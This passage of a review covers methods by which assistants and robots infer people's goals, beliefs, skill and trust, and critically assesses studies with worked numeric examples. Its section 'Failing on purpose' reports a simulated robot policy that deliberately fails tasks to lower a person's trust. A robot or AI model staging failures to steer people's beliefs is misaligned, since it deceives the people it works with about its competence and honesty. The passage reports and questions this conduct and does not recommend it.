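*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2026) feeds the probabilities of all the goals into the part of the system that decides how much to help. This keeps information that is lost when a system waits for one goal to pass a threshold. The observation model is also exponential, with a cost weighted 70% on the movement's error in angle and 30% on its error in size, both measured against the ideal movement towards a goal. Suppose someone moves straight towards a pill bottle and 60° away from a water glass, at the ideal speed for both. The angle is about 1.05 radians, so the odds for the bottle over the glass roughly double at β = 1 and rise about ninefold at β = 3.

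Farhadi and colleagues offer a proof that the best amount of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. This cannot hold in every case, though it makes sense when a wrong guess would pull the person off course. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best share of robot control is 0.2 for the glass and 0.8 for the small bottle, which needs more precision, and that the loss grows with the square of the error. If both goals are equally likely, the best share is 0.5. If the assistant then becomes certain that the person wants the glass, the best share drops to 0.2, so the best amount of help falls as uncertainty falls.

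Their training method also adjusts the goal estimator to improve the assistance itself. In scenes where the goal was very uncertain, they report completion times 23% better than those of systems that infer the goal first and then choose the help. Because of this training, a goal the estimator rates at 70% may not be the person's actual goal 70% of the time, so other parts of an assistant should not treat its estimates as probabilities without checking them.

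### Beliefs and desires together

An action can look pointless unless the assistant infers what the person believes as well as what they want, as in the example of the misplaced phone.

The 2009 paper left beliefs out by assuming that everyone knows the layout. Sixteen people watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 such clips, their ratings fit the assumption that the dot would take an efficient route to its goal. For instance, when the dot walked around a wall that had a gap in it, people gave a lower rating to the goal it could have reached sooner through the gap.

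Baker and colleagues compared several explanations for an indirect route. The dot might be moving noisily towards one fixed goal, have changed its goal, or have a smaller goal to reach on the way. The model with changing goals fitted the ratings best, at β = 2 and a 25% chance of a change after each action. This chance is a transition model, and it sets how much earlier actions count, from as much as the latest one at 0% to not at all at 100%.

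*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gave a first account of joint inference, and *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presented a fuller model. The main example is a student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. The student can see the Korean truck from his office. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, even though it never appeared.

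For a single action, the model computes

P(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | P, B₀) × P(P | S) × P(B₀, D, S).

Here A is the action, D is what the student desires, P is what he sees, S is the situation, and B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after he looks. The model starts at the right of the formula with how likely each combination was beforehand, then works out what he could see from where he stood. It updates his belief by Bayes' rule and calculates how likely someone with that belief and those desires would be to act as he did. This last calculation uses the noisily rational model, with a small penalty for each step he walks.

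A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the student is either sure that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck or sure that it holds the Mexican truck, and that all six combinations of favourite truck and belief are equally likely at first.

| Favourite truck | Expects in far spot | P(walks past Korean truck) | P(turns back on seeing Lebanese truck) | Probability after both actions |
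|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Korean | Mexican | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Lebanese | Lebanese | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Lebanese | Mexican | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mexican | Lebanese | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Mexican | Mexican | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

When he walks past the Korean truck, the other two become equally likely to be his favourite, at 0.45 each. When he then turns back, the probability that he prefers the Mexican truck rises to 0.64, with the Korean at 0.23 and the Lebanese at 0.13, the same order the observers gave. The probability that he had expected to find the Mexican truck also rises, from 0.50 to 0.71, although he now knows it isn't there. The two estimates rise together because the detour is more likely if he both wanted the Mexican truck and expected to find it.

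A person's actions can also reveal facts about the world. If the student walks around the building and doesn't come back, an observer who cannot see the far spot can infer that a truck is parked there and that he prefers it to the Korean one. An assistant could use a person's behaviour in the same way to learn about things that its own sensors don't detect.

In the first of two experiments, people rated the student's desires and his initial belief in many such scenes. In the second, they also had to infer the trucks' locations from his movements. Baker and colleagues report that the full model matched people's judgements accurately in both. They compared it with a version in which the student always knows the true state of the world, another in which walking takes no effort, and a formula that maps movements directly onto judgements, with 10 adjustable weights in the first experiment and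 48 in the second. The comparisons suggested that each part of the full model improved the fit.

The experiments measured how well the model's inferences matched the judgements of observers, who were themselves guessing. The student was fictional, so nobody could check the guesses against a real person's desires and beliefs. The researchers also chose β to fit the observers' judgements. The results are therefore good evidence that people interpret others as roughly rational planners, but much weaker evidence that an assistant using this model would be right about a real person, since it might reproduce the observers' mistakes.

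### What a person could have seen

In the lunch example, much of the evidence about the student's own belief comes from his actions. An assistant can also infer what a person believes from what they have been able to see. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a robot that follows someone around a house.

The robot keeps two maps of where things are, one for itself and one for the person. Both maps start with the same tidy house. When the robot sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, and finds the objects in their field of view that no wall would block. It then copies those objects' current positions from its own map to the person's. If it loses sight of the person, it assumes they took a short route between the two sightings and fills in what they would have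 seen along the way.

In the test, the owners of a simulated home left it tidy, someone moved most of the objects, and one owner came back and walked through the rooms for about a minute. The robot's estimate of where that person believed each object to be was off by 0.36 metres on average. Some of this error came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved. Giving the robot perfect object detection and perfect knowledge of the person's posture and route made no real difference, and the average error stayed between 0.34 and 0.38 metres in every combination.

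That result may overstate how well the system would work with real people, because the simulated person noticed every object in view and remembered it in the same way as the robot. Real people walk past things without noticing them. Kolb and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest replacing the yes-or-no rule with a probability that depends on, for example, how long an object was in view. They also ran the system on a physical robot, but measured its accuracy only in simulation.

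Once the robot has both maps, it can tell the person about objects that have moved without the person knowing. A language model chose which of these objects mattered for nine activities, such as cooking or doing the laundry. When it was given the objects one at a time and reasoned about each, 77% of its picks were relevant, but it found only 41% of the relevant objects. When it was given the whole list at once, only 56% of its picks were relevant, but it found 86% of the relevant objects. The researchers favour the first approach because they expect people would rather get few reminders than wrong ones.

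The method ignores what the person does with their knowledge, so it cannot discover that they missed something. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bowl has moved and the robot estimates a 90% chance that the person noticed on the way through the kitchen. The person then looks for the bowl in its old cupboard. If 5% of people who noticed the move would look there, and 80% of people who didn't, the chance that the person missed it rises from 10% to 64%. The lunch model combines both kinds of evidence in this way, and doing so here would let the robot correct its assumption about what the person saw.

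### Skill

Bayesian Knowledge Tracing infers skill from right and wrong answers with four numbers: the probability that the student has mastered the skill at the start, the probability of learning it at each step, and the guess and slip probabilities introduced earlier. Suppose these are 0.4, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented values), and the student answers correctly. The probability of mastery becomes

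0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75.

The student may also have learned something from the exercise, so the probability of mastery rises again, to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. The predicted chance of a right answer to the next question is 0.79 × 0.9 + 0.21 × 0.2, or about 0.75. If the first answer had been wrong, the probability of mastery would have fallen to 0.08 and then risen to 0.22.

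The guess probability strongly affects how much a right answer reveals. On a true-or-false question it would be about 0.5, and the same right answer would raise the estimated probability of mastery only from 0.4 to 0.55, before accounting for any learning. Help from the assistant can also make a right answer less informative, because a student who has just read a hint can answer correctly without having mastered the skill. *StanBKT* describes an earlier study of a reading tutor in which help increased the rate of learning and also changed students' immediate performance through the guess probability. An assistant that treats assisted and unassisted answers alike will probably overestimate the skill of the people it helps most.

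Some versions add a probability of forgetting. If that probability is 0.05, the student above would end at 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75, because the expected forgetting would cancel the expected learning. Adding forgetting also brings the model closer to the accuracy of neural networks in predicting answers on several datasets, according to comparisons that *StanBKT* cites. Although the parameters have intuitive names, different values can sometimes fit the same answers equally well.

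Item response theory, the usual approach in standardised testing, describes skill in a different way. It places each person's ability and each question's difficulty on a common scale. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability of a right answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time, and a person whose ability is one unit higher answers correctly 73% of the time. The same curve describes a noisily rational choice between two actions at β = 1. Richer versions of the model add a parameter for how sharply each question separates strong from weak candidates, and another for guessing.

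The Rasch model accounts for how hard each question is. On an easy question with a difficulty of −3, someone with an ability of 1 is right 98% of the time and someone with an ability of −1 is right 88% of the time, so a right answer is only weak evidence of higher ability. On a question with a difficulty of 1, the figures are 50% and 12%, so a right answer favours the higher ability by about four to one. But if two people answer the same set of questions, their estimated abilities depend only on how many each gets right. In richer versions of the model, it also matters which ones they get right. Standard knowledge tracing treats all the questions on a skill as equally hard, although one variant gives each question its own guess and slip probabilities.

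Ordinary item response theory assumes that ability stays the same throughout the test, while knowledge tracing expects it to change with practice. Item response theory, with its scale of ability and difficulty, is therefore better for an assistant that must judge someone's level from ten varied questions. Knowledge tracing is better over weeks of practice on one skill, when changes in ability matter more. Both methods need somebody to mark each answer right or wrong, and an assistant helping someone cook or work on a spreadsheet often has no such marks.

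### Capability across tasks

Without marked answers, an assistant has to judge what a person can do from how they go about a task. In Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, a person leaves a household robot to carry a bulky object. The person may be unable to lift the object or may just prefer to do something else.

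Avoiding a task is often weak evidence that a person can't do it. Suppose 20% of people can't lift an object and always leave it, while 60% of those who can lift it also leave it (invented figures). If a robot sees someone leave the object, the probability that they can't lift it rises only from 20% to 29%. Seeing them lift it once would show that they can.

Tisnikar and colleagues represent a person as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as the ability to pick things up in the study. These should stay the same from task to task, so what the robot learns while tidying one room is useful in another. The robot samples many possible lists, plans how it and the person would do the observed task under each one, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. It uses the share of kept lists that include a capability as the probability that the person has it. This avoids calculating the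 exact probability of a whole sequence of actions, which would be too difficult here.

In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks, but the simulated partner planned its actions with the same kind of model that the robot used to interpret them. In a cooking game with 10 capabilities, where many plans work equally well, the method got about a fifth of the capabilities wrong after five tasks. It assigned simulated partners fewer actions they couldn't perform, but for two of the three types of partner it hardly reduced how often they had to correct the robot. Knowing what a partner could do was not enough to predict which of several good plans they would follow.

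People's behaviour varied even more. Fifteen participants each played 15 rounds of the cooking game, giving 225 records. The game blocked some actions, such as handling vegetables, so the researchers knew each player's true capabilities. The original method compared each record with one plan per list. It rejected almost all the lists, and its error rates for the three types of restriction were 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46. A revised version accepted a list if any of up to 50 varied plans resembled the player's behaviour, which reduced the error rates to 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27.

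Comparing behaviour with many reasonable plans is clearly better than comparing it with one, but the remaining errors are large. Players of the first type could not handle any of the three vegetables, and players of the third could not handle either plate or deliver a dish, so both types lacked three of the ten capabilities. An assistant that assumed everyone could do everything would have had an error rate of 0.30 for each type, almost the same as the revised method's 0.29 and 0.27. The error rate also gives equal weight to overlooking a real limitation, which leads the robot to leave people work they cannot do, and inferring one that does not exist, which leads it to take over work they can do.

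## What does accepting or refusing help reveal about trust?

An assistant can learn about a person's trust from whether they let it carry out a task, overrule it or take the task back. Models of trust differ mainly in which other influences on this choice they include, such as the stakes or the person's workload or ability to spot bad advice.

### Taking back control

*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes OPTIMo, a model that estimates a supervisor's trust in a robot every three seconds. Twenty-one roboticists watched a simulated drone follow roads, forest paths and coastlines, and could take over the steering at any moment.

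Trust in OPTIMo is a number from 0 to 1. The transition model changes it according to the robot's performance, which is 1 when the robot is doing its job and 0 when it is failing:

expected trust = previous trust + w₀ + w₁ × performance + w₂ × change in performance.

Xu fitted these weights separately for each person. For one participant they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029, so three seconds of good work raise this person's trust by 0.0064. The first three seconds of a failure lower it by 0.0118, and each further three seconds lower it by 0.0089. Making up for a 30-second failure would therefore take about 42 seconds of good work.

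The observation model gives the probability that the person takes over. For the same participant it is

P(takes over) = S(131.2 − 157.1 × trust − 9887 × change in trust + 83.84 × e),

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and the variable e in the last term is 1 if the person is due to switch the drone to a new route and 0 otherwise. If trust is steady and no switch is due, the probability of a takeover is 0.996 at a trust of 0.80 and only 0.09 at 0.85. But a drop of 0.01 within three seconds has as much effect as a trust level that is lower by 0.63. This person's takeovers are therefore much better evidence that trust has just fallen than that it is low. When a switch of route is due and trust is steady, the model predicts a takeover even at full trust, so the takeover reveals almost nothing.

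OPTIMo also uses people's own reports of their trust. Participants pressed buttons to show that their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated their trust after each session of about a minute. Xu fitted the model to five sessions per person and used it to predict the ratings in the next five. The typical error was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. These predictions used the button presses as well as the takeovers, so they don't show how much an assistant could learn from takeovers alone.

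Participants in the same experiment flew each route twice. Their trust ratings differed significantly between the two rounds, but their rate of takeovers did not. A person's trust can apparently change without a clear change in how often they take over.

### The stakes of letting a robot try

When the robot reaches for an object in the table-clearing task described earlier, the person either stays put or takes the object themselves, which scores 0 points. Chen and colleagues model this choice using the person's trust and the points at stake.

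Trust, written θ, is a number from 1 to 7. It determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed, b = S(γθ + η), with γ and η fitted separately for each kind of object. The person then stays put with probability

S(b × score for success + (1 − b) × score for failure).

This is the noisily rational model with β = 1. The table shows what it implies if a person with high trust expects the robot to succeed 90% of the time, a person with low trust expects 50%, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to high and low trust. The scores are from the experiment, but the 90% and 50% figures are invented.

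| Object | Score for success | Score for failure | P(stays put), high trust | P(stays put), low trust | P(high trust) after the person stays put |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If the person instead steps in to save the glass, the probability of high trust falls from 0.50 to 0.13.

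The formula has a weakness when the stakes are low. It predicts that someone who is certain the robot will succeed with the bottle will stay put only 73% of the time, because S(1) is 0.73. Fitting β as well, instead of fixing it at 1, would let the model describe people who reliably leave the bottle to the robot.

The transition model is linear with normally distributed noise. If trust is θ before an object is handled, the expected trust afterwards is mθ + k, where m and k depend on what happened, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. If m were 0.7 and k were 0.5 after a failure (invented values), expected trust would fall from 6 to 4.7, but only from 3 to 2.6. In the fitted model, too, people with higher trust lose more of it after a failure, and people with lower trust gain more after a success.

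When the person steps in, their trust stays about the same or falls slightly. Low trust can therefore last even if the robot is reliable, because someone who always steps in to protect the glass never sees the robot handle it safely.

Chen and colleagues fitted both parts of the model to 222 people who watched videos of the robot online, chose what to do about each object, and then answered four questions about their trust. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in another it often failed. The questionnaire connects the model's hidden trust value to what people reported, so that value is more than a summary of their choices.

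However, including trust only slightly improved how well the model fit those choices. The log-likelihood, a measure of fit, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it, which makes the observed choices about 21 times as probable under the model with trust. But that model has at least three more parameters. Under Akaike's criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra parameter should raise the log-likelihood by at least one unit, so the gain of 3.03 is at best barely enough to justify the added parameters.

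The researchers then used the model to choose the order in which the robot cleared the table, and compared this with a robot that ignored trust. That robot started with the glass because it was worth the most points. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In these tests the robot always succeeded, so any intervention lost the team points.

In the online test, with 201 people, participants intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass when the robot took trust into account. In the laboratory, 20 people worked with a real robot, ten in each group. Nobody in the trust-aware group intervened on the can, and interventions on the glass were 71% less frequent. With one glass per person, that must mean two interventions instead of seven. Team scores were significantly higher with the trust-aware robot in both tests.

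Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trust-aware robot apparently did better because it attempted the glass after people had seen it succeed with other objects. A fixed rule of starting with the least fragile object would have produced much the same order. The experiments did not test such a rule, so they are good evidence that the order matters but weak evidence that inferring each person's trust helped the robot.

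### Failing on purpose

High trust becomes a problem if the robot is likely to drop the glass, because the person should then step in. Chen and colleagues computed what the robot should do if it fails with the glass 90% of the time. Each attempt the person allows then loses the team 7.8 points on average. They also let the robot fail deliberately with any object, and cut the score for clearing a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so the team gave up fewer points when the robot failed with a bottle on purpose.

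The best policy found starts with the fish can, partly to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, the robot infers that trust is already low, so it has no reason to fail deliberately. If the person lets it take the can, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails with the bottles to lower it before reaching for the glass. The model predicts that the person is likely to step in at that point.

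In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy scored −1.36 points on average, compared with −1.65 for a policy designed to keep trust as high as possible. The researchers did not test deliberate failure on people. In the simulation, people respond to a staged failure as they would to a real one, but a real person who noticed the staging might lose trust in the robot's honesty as well as its competence. Whether an assistant should manipulate trust in this way is also an ethical question.

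### Is the hidden state trust or the last choice?

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of trust without asking participants about their trust. Participants searched buildings in a computer simulation and chose light or heavy armour before entering each one. A search took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear. Participants were not told that its recommendations were right 70% of the time.

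The robot's reports had three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the robot only reported whether it had found gunmen and made a recommendation about armour. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger its sensors detected, and the highest also included seven thermal images from inside the building. Each person completed three missions of 15 buildings, with one mission at each level. The researchers removed 25 of the 221 participants because of unusually slow responses, which left 196.

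In the fitted model, trust and workload are each either low or high. Both can change from building to building, depending on the robot's current recommendation, its transparency and whether its last recommendation was right. The model assumes that trust affects only whether the person agrees with the robot, and that workload affects only how long they take to respond. This lets the researchers fit the trust and workload parts separately and with less data.

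The average response time is about 0.7 seconds under low workload and about 3 seconds under high workload. But a person who distrusts a recommendation may also take longer to check it, and this model would attribute the delay entirely to workload, leaving its estimate of trust unchanged. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that trust and workload may affect each other.

The fitted link between trust and agreement is almost deterministic. People with low trust disagree with probability 0.997, and people with high trust agree with probability 0.979. The starting probability of high trust is 0.87. By Bayes' rule alone, a single disagreement reduces it to

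0.87 × 0.021 / (0.87 × 0.021 + 0.13 × 0.997) ≈ 0.13.

If the person agreed next time, the same rule would raise the estimate to 0.98. The estimate depends so heavily on the latest choice that the hidden state adds little information beyond that choice. With acceptance probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, as in the earlier invented example of the Bayes filter, the first disagreement would have reduced the estimate only to 0.66.

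The transition model gives another reason for doubt. When the robot recommends heavy armour, the probability that the person's next state is high trust is above 91%. The obvious explanation is that heavy armour is the cautious choice, since wearing it needlessly adds only four seconds. Akash and colleagues describe the behaviour as conservative. But because agreement in their model depends only on trust, the model can represent more frequent agreement with this advice only as a rise in trust. In the trust-POMDP of Chen and colleagues, the stakes affect the choice directly, so a person can agree more readily when following bad advice would do little harm, without any change in trust. The driver model of Jeevanandam and Jain instead treats perceived risk as a separate hidden state.

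A model that predicts a person's next choice largely from the last one can be useful, but calling its hidden state "trust" implies more, for example that the state lasts through one odd refusal or carries over to another task with the same robot. A simple test would be to check whether the person's earlier choices improve the prediction once the latest choice is known. If they do, people have some lasting tendency that this model mostly misses.

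The researchers also used the model to choose the robot's transparency for each building. They balanced good decisions against fast responses, giving decisions 50%, 91% or 95% of the weight. With 50%, the robot never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to examine. With the higher weights, it showed them when high trust was very likely, so that people would notice its mistakes.

The tests used data from 197 new participants. Among the fixed transparency levels, the highest led to the best decisions but the slowest responses. All three adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures. The policy with a weight of 91% led to better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. The adaptive policies gave the designers more ways to trade accuracy for speed, but the results do not show that tracking trust and workload removed the trade-off.

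### What an acceptance rate hides

Suppose an assistant's advice is right 75% of the time (all the numbers in this example are invented). One user accepts 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Another accepts 75% of both. Their overall acceptance rates are

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.75 and 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75.

If each question has two possible answers, and a user who rejects the advice picks the other one, the first user gets 85% of the answers right and the second gets 62.5%. The second user would do better by accepting all the advice. An assistant that inferred trust from the acceptance rate would treat the two users alike.

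Signal detection theory separates discernment, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, from willingness to accept advice. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less sound to the person, who accepts it if its apparent soundness passes a threshold. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice. Discernment, written d′, is the average difference in apparent soundness between the two, measured in standard deviations. A lower threshold means the person is more willing to accept advice.

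If the impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean. For the first user, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), or about 1.8. For the second it is 0. Making the first user more willing to accept would hardly help. With the best possible threshold, they would accept about 80% of the advice and get 85.5% of the answers right, half a percentage point more than before.

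This distinction offers another explanation for some refusals in the armour experiment. In most conditions of the fitted model, thermal images were the most likely of the three report types to move people from high to low trust. But seeing inside a building also helps people tell which recommendations are wrong, so they might refuse more of those even if their attitude to the robot has not changed. Akash and colleagues also attribute the change to better-informed decisions, but their model can only represent it as lower trust.

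To estimate discernment, an assistant needs to find out whether its advice was right. Suppose it starts with a 0.5 probability that its user is the discerning one. If the user accepts some advice and the assistant never learns whether the advice was right, the probability stays at 0.5, because both users accept 75% of advice overall. If the advice turns out to have been wrong, the probability falls to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.75), or about 0.29.

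*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each kind of failing worsens decisions. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that the final decision follows the AI when the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own. This excludes cases where people agree with the AI without relying on it.

Guo and colleagues compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and both the person's and the AI's judgements, and chooses between them as well as the evidence allows. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this ideal decision-maker follows the AI. *Reliance loss* is what even the ideal decision-maker would lose if they had to follow the AI as often as the person does. *Discrimination loss* is what the person loses beyond that by following the AI in the wrong cases.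 Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the value of combining the two judgements well, which is the ideal decision-maker's score minus the better of the scores from always following the AI and always following oneself.

Suppose that the two users above disagree with the AI in 100 cases, with one point for each right answer. The AI is right in 75 of them. An ideal decision-maker would follow it in 75 cases, where it is right 72 times, and reject it in the other 25, where it is wrong 22 times, for a score of 72 + 22 = 94. Always following the AI would score 75, so the value of combining the judgements is 19 points.

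| User | Follows the AI | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of right and 30% of wrong advice | 75% | 85 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Accepts 75% of both | 75% | 62.5 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 75 | 1 | 0 |

The first two users rely on the AI exactly as much as they should, so encouraging them to trust it either more or less would not address their losses. They need help recognising bad advice. The third user follows the AI too often but still scores higher than the second.

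Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues also found too much reliance, but it accounted for very little of the loss. Most came from people accepting the AI's recommendation on the wrong questions.

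In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering their judgements. Telling people how accurate the AI was led to better results than highlighting parts of the review. The reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but people who were told the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

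The size of these losses depends on how well anyone could have told good recommendations from bad. The main analysis used an upper estimate of the ideal score, which partly treats chance outcomes as predictable, so the losses may include some mistakes people could not have avoided. The researchers report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions. The method also requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's, and an assistant in everyday use often doesn't have that answer.

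### Which beliefs can an assistant recover?

Pynadath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams*, tested how much a robot could infer about people's attitudes from whether they followed its advice. The 73 participants came from a US military school. In each of up to eight missions, a participant searched 15 buildings with a different robot and decided whether to wear protective gear. In the mission that the paper describes in detail, the robots wrongly declared three buildings safe. After each mission, participants answered 43 questions about the robot, the task and themselves.

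In that mission, the robot declared 14 buildings safe and one dangerous. Eleven people followed all of its recommendations, and eight ignored only the three that were wrong. Another five never wore the gear, so they followed 14 recommendations and ignored the one warning. These five had an acceptance rate of 93%, compared with 80% for the eight who made no mistakes, even though the five did the same thing whatever the robot recommended. The researchers suggest that people who never wore the gear in any mission disliked the 20-second wait to put it on, so their choice may have been unrelated to trust.

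To predict a person's answers, Pynadath and colleagues found the other participants whose 15 decisions matched that person's most often. They used the distribution of those participants' answers as the prediction and compared it with the distribution of everyone's answers. For example, one person rated their agreement that the robot was capable at 6 out of 7. The probability of that rating was 60% based on the similar participants' answers and 23% based on everyone's.

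Averaged over the missions, using similar behaviour improved predictions of people's opinions of the robot's capability for 83.6% of participants. The weakest result was 64.8%, for people's trust in the decisions they would make without the robot. When the researchers used only sequences of decisions that at least five people had shared, these figures fell to 74.6% and 42.4%. For questions about whether people understood how the robot worked, this restricted method did little better than chance. Following advice therefore seems to reveal more about a person's opinion of the robot than about their self-confidence or understanding.

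These percentages count all predictions that improved, including any that were still wrong. Some of the improvement may also have come from differences between the robots. Half of the robots stated how confident they were in each assessment, and nobody got every decision right without that information, so a perfect sequence of decisions meant that the person had one of those robots. If people also considered those robots more capable, their behaviour would predict their ratings partly because it revealed which kind of robot they had. An assistant already has a record of its own explanations, so it would learn nothing new about the person from that part of the prediction.

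The timing of the robots' mistakes also affected how much people's behaviour revealed. Until a robot made a mistake, someone who checked its advice carefully and someone who followed it blindly could make the same decisions. Most of the errors came after the fifth building. The restricted method gave better predictions about the robot's capability for 65.6% of participants after five decisions and for 77.5% after ten. For people's ratings of their own success, the figure rose from 49.4% to 68.0%.

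## When can two human states be told apart?

In the search missions, a robot's mistakes eventually made it possible to tell careful checkers from blind followers. Some pairs of states cannot be told apart even with an endless record, because every possible record has the same probability under both. Such states are *observationally equivalent*.

For a single observation Y, Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, call two states u₁ and u₂ equivalent if P(Y | u₁) = P(Y | u₂). When the state can change, the equality has to hold for whole records. Leaving out the situation and the assistant's moves, states z and z′ are equivalent if

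P(a₁, a₂, …, aₜ | z₁ = z) = P(a₁, a₂, …, aₜ | z₁ = z′)

for every number of steps t and every sequence of actions. As with the water bottle and the wine glass, the answer depends on which situations the data include.

An assistant may have the correct model of people and still be unable to tell which state a particular person is in. Or it may lack the model and need to infer the acceptance probabilities and chances of change from records of behaviour. A parameter is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, up to a stated ambiguity. A favourable result for one of these problems is not always favourable for the other, as an example below shows.

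### Groups of states, and the help they call for

Suppose first that the model is known. In a variation on the invented budget example, people who distrust the assistant and people who are sure of their own sum both accept its suggestion 35% of the time, and nobody's state changes. The four hidden states then form three groups, called equivalence classes. Distrust and overconfidence share one class, and each of the other two states has its own.

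Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 30% for distrust and 20% for overconfidence. A long run of dismissals and acceptances might show that the person is in one of these two states, raising the probabilities to 60% and 40%. These figures only repeat the starting odds of 3 to 2, though they could be mistaken for a finding about the person.

Jiao and colleagues give ½ × (1 − TV) as the lowest possible error rate for an assistant choosing between two equally likely states. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two states. With acceptance rates of 0.8 and 0.3, TV after one action is 0.5, so the assistant guesses wrong at least 25% of the time. With rates of 0.55 and 0.50, the minimum error rate is 47.5%. For equivalent states it is 50%, and Jiao and colleagues prove that repeated observations of the same kind never reduce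 it. A different kind of observation, such as the person's response to a deliberate test, could still reduce it.

Many of these ambiguities are harmless because the assistant only has to distinguish states that call for different help. Jiao and colleagues show that the right response is identifiable exactly when all the states in each equivalence class call for the same response. They present this as a new use of a standard mathematical fact.

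In the budget example, the condition fails if the assistant must choose between explaining its suggestion, which suits the distrustful person, and pointing to the missing row, which suits the overconfident one. If one message can do both, the condition holds and the assistant no longer needs to know which person it is helping. Redesigning the help in this way may be easier than finding better evidence to tell the two people apart.

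How much an ambiguity matters also depends on how common the states are. Jiao and colleagues distinguish the worst possible error within an equivalence class from the average error. If 99% of the people in a class are distrustful and 1% are overconfident, an assistant that always assumes distrust is wrong only 1% of the time. But the average error is a poor guide if the wrong assumption would seriously harm that 1%.

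### Trust and self-confidence

A person who accepts advice may trust the assistant a great deal, or may have little confidence in their own answer. Suppose that trust is how often the person expects the assistant to be right, that self-confidence is how often they expect to be right alone, and that

P(accept) = S(5 × (trust − self-confidence)),

where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) as before. The formula and its numbers are invented. Someone with trust of 0.9 and self-confidence of 0.6 accepts with probability S(1.5), or about 82%. So does someone with trust of 0.6 and self-confidence of 0.3. The first thinks they would do fairly well alone. The second expects to be wrong most of the time and might welcome some teaching, but their acceptance rates would never show the difference.

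Observing more tasks or more assistants doesn't remove the ambiguity. Adding 0.1 to all of a person's levels of trust and self-confidence leaves the differences between them unchanged, and so every acceptance probability stays the same. Similarly, adding one unit to every ability and every difficulty in the Rasch model changes no prediction. Testers can fix the zero point by convention because they only need comparisons, but an assistant needs the actual level to tell whether someone lacks confidence.

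There is experimental evidence that reliance depends on both trust and self-confidence. In his 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee had operators run a simulated pasteurisation plant. They could control parts of it by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each person accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of the three controllers.

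Lee could study trust and self-confidence separately because he asked operators about each. An assistant that sees only whether operators used the controllers would have to infer both from one series of choices. Individual biases, which corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation, add a third unknown, since someone may use a machine because they like machines in general, regardless of what they think of that one.

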